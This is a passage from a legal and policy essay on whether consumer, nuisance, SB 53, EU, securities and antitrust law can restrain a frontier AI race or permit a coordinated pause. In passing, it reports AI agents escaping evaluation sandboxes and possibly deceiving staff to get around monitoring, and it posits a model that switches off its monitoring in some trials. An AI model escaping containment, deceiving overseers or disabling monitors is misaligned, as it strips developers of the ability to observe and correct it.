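California could argue that SB 53 required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says it did not, because the attack caused no death, injury or catastrophe and began in a safety evaluation. But developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even when nobody is hurt. The law exempts deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deception of its own staff. The state would still have to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI, and did not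 just escape while nobody was looking.

### The European Union's code

The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. A developer that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a framework, share it with the EU's AI Office and judge the risks of its most capable models by criteria it set beforehand. If the risks are not acceptable, the developer must not continue developing or selling the model until it has reduced them. Because the code covers development as well as release, it could affect a training run. SB 53 would do so only if the developer's own framework covers training.

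OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The EU's AI Act requires every developer of such models to assess and reduce the most serious risks, whether or not it signed. Signing is a convenient way to show compliance, and a developer that hasn't signed must show it some other way.

The penalties are also much larger than California's. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, compared with at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. For a developer worried about falling behind, losing access to Europe might matter more than a fine. A developer that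 meets the code's requirements can still work as fast as it likes.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, while it was trying to regain the lead in AI programming. The model was the first the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the framework called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. It accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53 by releasing the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

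OpenAI said it had complied. It called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said a model needed the extra safeguards only if it could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on indirect tests and its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for long independent tasks.

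A judge would first have to decide what OpenAI's framework required. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, didn't find it ambiguous. If it was, a judge might hesitate to let OpenAI choose the more convenient meaning of its own rule just as it wanted to release a model. OpenAI gave its interpretation in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could have clarified the rule earlier, before it had a commercial reason to prefer one reading.

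SB 53 excuses a misleading statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but good faith doesn't excuse a failure to comply with the framework. OpenAI could therefore have broken the law even if it honestly believed it was following its rules.

The Midas Project could not take the question to court itself, because only the attorney general can seek the penalty. His office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, thought a violation would be embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers. They can choose almost any safety plan and change it when they like, provided they follow it and are honest about it. A developer that wants to avoid such disputes can write a stricter framework and keep to it, or write a vaguer one that it can hardly break, which is less of a burden in a race.

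### Anthropic's prospectus

Investors can also sue over safety claims. Under American securities law, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses if the company's registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained a materially false statement or was misleading because it left out a material fact. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't use that defense.

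In the 10 November 2026 version of its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might do more damage than the whole insurance industry could cover. It also disclosed that it had met its warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. Anthropic might have announced this anyway, but a company about to sell shares takes a serious legal risk if it leaves out a problem it knows about.

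Warnings protect a company only if they are accurate. Suppose Larkspur tells investors that its models "could" switch off their monitoring, when one of them has already done so in 4 of 200 trials. Courts have let investors sue over similar warnings, because the companies described past events as mere possibilities. If someone paid $83 a share and the price is $50 when she sues, she might recover up to $33 a share, less any part of the fall that Larkspur can show had another cause.

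Statements of opinion are harder to challenge. If Larkspur writes that it believes its safeguards are adequate, investors can't win just by showing that the safeguards failed. But the US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for that opinion. The safety staff's request for three more months of tests could well be such a fact.

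Amodei's promise at the listing to take as long as safety required was not in the prospectus. An investor who sued over it would have to show that he knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true. If he meant it and Anthropic later changed its plans, the promise would not have been fraudulent, though repeating it afterwards might be.

All these rules protect people who buy shares, not people whom an AI model might hurt. If a prospectus said plainly that the company would skip every safety test to stay ahead of its rivals, investors could hardly claim they had been deceived about it. But other claimants could use the admission. Two days after Anthropic published its warning about insurance, four nonprofits quoted the warning in a lawsuit against the company.

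### Can these laws reach the decision to race?

The table shows how each law would apply to three things Larkspur might do because of a rival. These are predictions, since courts have hardly begun to apply these laws to AI developers.

| | Larkspur starts a training run early and gives up safety research | Larkspur releases a model with its biological weapons check unfinished | Larkspur tells the public that it finished the check |
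| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Consumer protection** | Probably lawful | Uncertain, stronger if Larkspur had advertised the check | Unlawful |
| **Public nuisance** | Lawful unless the training itself endangers the public | Possibly unlawful | Not unlawful by itself |
| **SB 53** | Lawful unless its framework required the research | Unlawful if its framework required the check | Unlawful |
| **EU code** | A breach only if the risks were unacceptable | Probably a breach | A breach if it also told the AI Office |
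| **Securities law** | Lawful if investors had accurate information | Lawful if investors had accurate information | Unlawful if it misled investors on something important |

These laws work best against deception, broken commitments and visible danger, and a decision to train sooner usually involves none of them. With careful legal advice, Larkspur could race for years without breaking these laws if it promised little, disclosed the risks and kept its test environments secure.

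Nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 and asked a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) draws heavily on statements by the companies' executives, including Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". The groups argue that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent such harm. They call five practices unlawful, including letting AI improve itself and developing AGI at all, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

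A company cannot lawfully pursue its mission by unlawful means. If a judge ruled that OpenAI's and Anthropic's work on AGI was unlawful, the companies could no longer defend it as consistent with their public-benefit obligations by arguing that they are more careful than their rivals.

The nonprofits face serious obstacles, however. Private claimants can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits may try to rely on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the state's Supreme Court held that staff time a doctors' group had spent opposing an insurer's policy could count as such a loss. They would then have to persuade a judge that building a dangerous technology is an unfair business practice even when the developer is open about the danger. Judges may well prefer to leave a decision about a whole industry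 to legislators. The executives' warnings show that they know about the risks, but they can reply that those risks are why careful companies should do the work.

A single developer that stops may fall behind its competitors. The suit avoids this problem among the five companies because an order would apply to all of them at the same time. The order would not apply to developers in China.

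## May a developer lawfully slow down, alone or with its rivals?

Directors accused of racing might answer that the law gave them no choice. Investors could sue them for slowing down alone, and agreeing with rivals to slow down could break antitrust law, which protects competition. The investors would probably lose, but antitrust law is a more serious obstacle, at least to a joint pause.

### Slowing down alone

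Suppose Larkspur has a finished model, and its directors vote to test it for three more months at a cost of $2 billion in sales.

If Larkspur is a charity, it has no owners to complain about the lost profit. The directors need only inform themselves and honestly believe that waiting serves the charity's purpose. If Larkspur is a PBC, a stockholder with enough shares could sue over how the directors balanced the competing interests, but section 365(b) protects an informed, disinterested decision to wait just as it protects a decision to release. A stockholder of OpenAI Group would have an even weaker case, because the mission-only rule forbids the directors to consider her lost profits when they decide a safety issue.

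An ordinary corporation's directors have less freedom, but still a lot. In the 1960s the Chicago Cubs were the only major league baseball team that refused to play home games at night. A stockholder, William Shlensky, sued to make the club install lights so that it would sell more tickets. He alleged that its president, Philip Wrigley, refused only because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and worried about the effect on the neighbourhood. In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois court dismissed the case because Shlensky had not alleged fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest. The judges added that a worse neighbourhood might hurt the club in the long run. Larkspur's directors could similarly argue that a model that deletes hospital records might hurt the company in the long run. They would be legally vulnerable only if they announced, as craigslist's owners did, that they were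 not aiming to make profits for stockholders.

Besides suing, unhappy investors at most companies can vote out the directors, but outside investors don't control the boards of Anthropic or OpenAI Group. They can still sell their shares or refuse to invest more, which would hurt a developer with large computing bills. Directors may take this commercial pressure seriously, but it doesn't legally oblige them to race.

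Developers have slowed down alone. Anthropic delayed its latest model less than two weeks after its listing, and Fortune reported in late September 2026 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had escaped a sandbox again.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that a developer that really decides alone to pause is unlikely to break this rule, even if it hopes its rivals will follow, because it has agreed with nobody. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors doesn't prove an agreement, since each may have had its own reasons.

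But companies can form an agreement without a contract or a secret meeting. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and asked them to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas. The distributors then took much the same steps. The Supreme Court found an agreement because each distributor knew the plan and knew it depended on the others. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, can also act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts.

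Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under this law in federal court in California on 18 September 2026. They argue that the companies made an illegal agreement to slow down, largely in a single day, 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say slower progress makes their subscriptions worth less. They built their complaint from the companies' public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

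Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin work on safety. The subscribers can present this exchange as an offer and an acceptance. The companies could respond that neither man named a speed, a date or a model, so nobody could tell whether a developer was keeping to the agreement. Altman also resisted Anthropic's call for slower development in October, which seems inconsistent with an agreement. I think the subscribers would need private messages, or a slowdown that only an agreement could explain, to prove there was one.

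### Automatic illegality and the rule of reason

If there is an agreement, a judge has to choose how to assess it. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal *per se*, or automatically. The claimant doesn't have to show that such an agreement caused harm, and the companies can't defend it by showing that it did some good.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The claimant must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing quality. The companies can then show that it also helps competition. If they do, the claimant can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit. If the claimant can't show this, the court weighs the agreement's harm to competition against its benefit to competition.

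The choice of legal standard often decides the case. A developer that misjudges it may have to pay a private plaintiff three times her losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute executives who make automatically illegal agreements. Felstead worries that the possibility of a suit discourages developers from cooperating on safety, even when a court would allow it.

### Why safety was no defence for the engineers

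The National Society of Professional Engineers had a rule against competitive bidding. A client who wanted a bridge had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to bid too low and then cut corners, and that people could die if the bridge collapsed.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether competition would make bridges less safe. Under the rule of reason, companies may argue that their agreement promotes competition, but not that competition itself harms the public, because Congress has already decided otherwise. The Court said that exempting dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

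This is very awkward for frontier developers because the engineers' argument is almost the same as the argument that AI companies will skip safety tests unless they agree to slow down. An AI catastrophe could be far worse than a collapsed bridge, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on the size of the danger.

But the Court did not object to an engineer who refuses to bid low, and it accepted that a professional body's ethical rules may sometimes promote competition. Developers could similarly defend an agreement to publish test results in a common format, since customers can choose better when they know which model is safer.

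Judges have reason to be wary of companies that agree to hold back technology. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing for years not to compete in developing pollution controls. The companies settled without admitting the charge. If the law had let them defend such a deal as responsible pacing, drivers might have waited even longer for cleaner cars.

### Sharing safety research

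Developers can usually share safety research lawfully. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Such an exchange doesn't restrict either company's output and may help both sell better products. Larkspur could also warn its rivals that a certain training method makes models disable the systems that monitor them.

The danger is that the researchers might also discuss their companies' commercial plans. If Larkspur's staff mention that its next model will come out in June at half the current price, rivals can use this to plan their own releases and prices. The companies should keep such details out of the meetings, or send the research through an independent body that removes them.

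### Common testing standards

Courts generally judge shared standards under the rule of reason. Developers could agree on how to test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and each could then decide for itself what to do with the result. Their agreement would be harder to defend if it said that nobody may sell a model that fails, and harder still if a new competitor couldn't afford the test.

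Companies have used safety standards against competitors. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel tubing for electrical wires feared competition from plastic tubing. They packed a fire safety association's meeting with about 230 recruits, who voted to keep plastic out of its electrical code. The Supreme Court refused to treat this as protected lobbying, although many governments adopted the code as law. An AI standards body would face less legal risk if academics and small developers could vote and if it published its evidence.

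### A joint pause in training

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for pausing dangerous AI development. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work too. The developers investigate, add safeguards, and resume only when they reach agreed safety thresholds. Felstead considers how antitrust law would treat four versions of the scheme.

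| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, perhaps under public pressure | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Pausing agreement | Developers sign a contract to pause when any of their models fails | High, since a court may treat it as an automatically illegal limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer signs separately with the same auditor and pauses when the auditor reports a failure | Uncertain |
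| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders developers to pause | None for obeying it |

Signing separately with an auditor doesn't remove the problem. If every developer knows that the others have signed the same terms, the contracts resemble the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would at least help developers argue for the rule of reason. They could compare themselves to a sports league, whose teams must agree on some rules before they can play. The comparison is a little strained, because developers have sold AI models for years without any agreement to pause.

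Even under the rule of reason, *Professional Engineers* would bar rivals from defending a joint pause by arguing that competition makes AI too dangerous. They would need a narrower argument, such as that customers won't buy AI agents at all until the industry can stop the agents from escaping.

### OpenAI assisting a rival

OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause combines two acts that antitrust law treats differently. If OpenAI only stopped, it would be acting alone. But it could hardly send engineers and computers to Anthropic without making a deal, and as Felstead points out, a court could see such a deal as an agreement between two competitors to limit output. If OpenAI handed over enough of its staff and equipment, regulators might also review the deal as a merger.

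OpenAI could reduce the risk by deciding to stop before it talks to anyone, and by limiting its assistance to safety work. A judge might still doubt that OpenAI decided to stop and decided to assist separately, because it has promised both together since 2018. OpenAI would do better to ask the Justice Department for its view in advance, and it could do so now with a hypothetical plan. Waiting until a rival is months from AGI would leave little time for an answer.

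### The European exemption

European Union law has a similar prohibition. Article 101(1) of the EU's main economic treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, and it expressly mentions limits on "technical development". However, Article 101(3) exempts an agreement that meets four conditions:

- It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
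- Every restriction is indispensable to that benefit.
- The companies don't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

The European Commission has accepted some benefits that an American court might refuse to count. In 1999 it exempted an agreement by most of Europe's washing machine makers to stop producing and importing their least efficient models. Machines would cost more, but the Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were worth more than seven times the extra cost. The makers could still compete on price, design and reliability.

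A temporary pause in training might qualify on similar reasoning. Avoiding a catastrophe benefits subscribers as well as everyone else, and developers could keep competing to sell their existing models. But they would need evidence that the pause reduces the risk, that a shorter one would not be enough, and that none of them would have paused anyway. They would also have to show that enough competition survived in a market where speed matters so much.

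The Commission doesn't accept every agreement that appears to help the environment. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission is also unlikely to welcome the idea that less competition makes AI safer, because its top antitrust official holds roughly the opposite view, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. A European exemption wouldn't protect developers in an American court, so they would need to satisfy both systems.

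### Guidance or an exemption?

Felstead proposes that the United States allow for safety cooperation through official guidance or through legislation modelled on existing laws on information sharing and joint research. In 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Companies can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan.

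Such a letter would help with testing standards. It would help less with a joint pause, because it does not bind courts or private claimants. The four subscribers could have sued even if the companies had a letter, and only legislation could reliably stop that kind of suit.

A 1993 law reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts judge qualifying ventures by the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits against their harm to competition, and ventures that notify the government risk paying only the claimant's actual losses, not three times as much. But the law generally doesn't cover agreements that restrict the members' other research, as a pause would. A new law would have to cover pauses explicitly, limit who may join and how long a pause may last, and specify who checks that it is necessary.

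Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One doubted that even guidance should weigh safety against competition, because of *Professional Engineers*. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had already shown that their incentives would not keep people safe. In Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a practising lawyer argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably right about research and standards. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

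### The calls for coordination in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published a paper on AI that builds AI and said it wanted a verifiable option to slow down. Verification matters because a developer that slows down needs to know that its rivals have too. The same month, Amodei called for mandatory testing for dangers including automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports.

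In July more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to set the pace deliberately. The 1,171 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that staff at Google and Meta also signed.

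The statement's signatories ask for the ability to slow down, not for a slowdown. That makes the statement easier for people at rival companies to sign and safer under antitrust law. One signatory, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Companies could probably work together on a way to detect large training runs, but agreeing on how large the runs could be would be much riskier.

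The federal government's response was mostly hostile. After Amodei's September essay, President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy", though he also announced an AI task force. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, gave his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. The administration later dismissed the exemption request as digging a moat to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

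Congress was divided over whether to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside it. Earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), other senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill. It does not appear to have become law by early December.

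The suspicion is reasonable, because leading developers who could agree on a speed limit might choose one that suited them and made it harder for newcomers to catch up. But a government that refuses an exemption for that reason could set the limit itself, and developers could lawfully obey it. In November Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits and rules for pacing.

### Could the duty require a developer to seek a shared limit?

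Antitrust law allows developers to ask for such a law, even together. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court allowed railroads to campaign jointly for laws that would hurt truckers, even though their motives were selfish. Even the subscribers suing over the alleged slowdown accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption.

No statute requires a charity or a PBC to lobby for a slower industry. But many of the reasons for not stopping alone do not apply to a shared limit. A less careful rival may take the lead if Larkspur stops alone, but if a law slows every serious rival, Larkspur keeps its place and gains time for safety research. Its stockholders might gain too, since in the race model both developers earned more when neither skipped precautions.

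The argument is strongest for the OpenAI Foundation, whose directors must pursue a good outcome for humanity regardless of who builds AGI. If they believe the race threatens that outcome and a shared limit would help, it is hard to see how they could justify not seeking one. Tax law restricts how much a charity may lobby, but the Group can do most of the lobbying. Anthropic's directors have more discretion because they must balance several interests. But if they feared the race and never asked how to slow it for everyone, they could not easily call their conduct responsible development.

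A court would be very unlikely to order either company to support a particular bill. Directors may reasonably think that a proposed limit is too weak to help, or that it would give China the lead or protect large companies from better newcomers. I think a court would at most enforce a duty to consider the question seriously, and perhaps only against directors who had been told of a grave danger and ignored it.

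Directors could still weaken their defence by failing to seek a shared limit. Suppose Larkspur's directors tell a judge that they released a model early because the company's rivals would not wait. The claimant can ask what they did to make waiting possible. They would have a good answer if they had asked the Justice Department to review a joint testing plan, supported a law that would bind Larkspur as well as its rivals, and paid for research on verifying a slowdown. If they had instead lobbied against every such law, a judge could reasonably doubt that they had wanted to wait.
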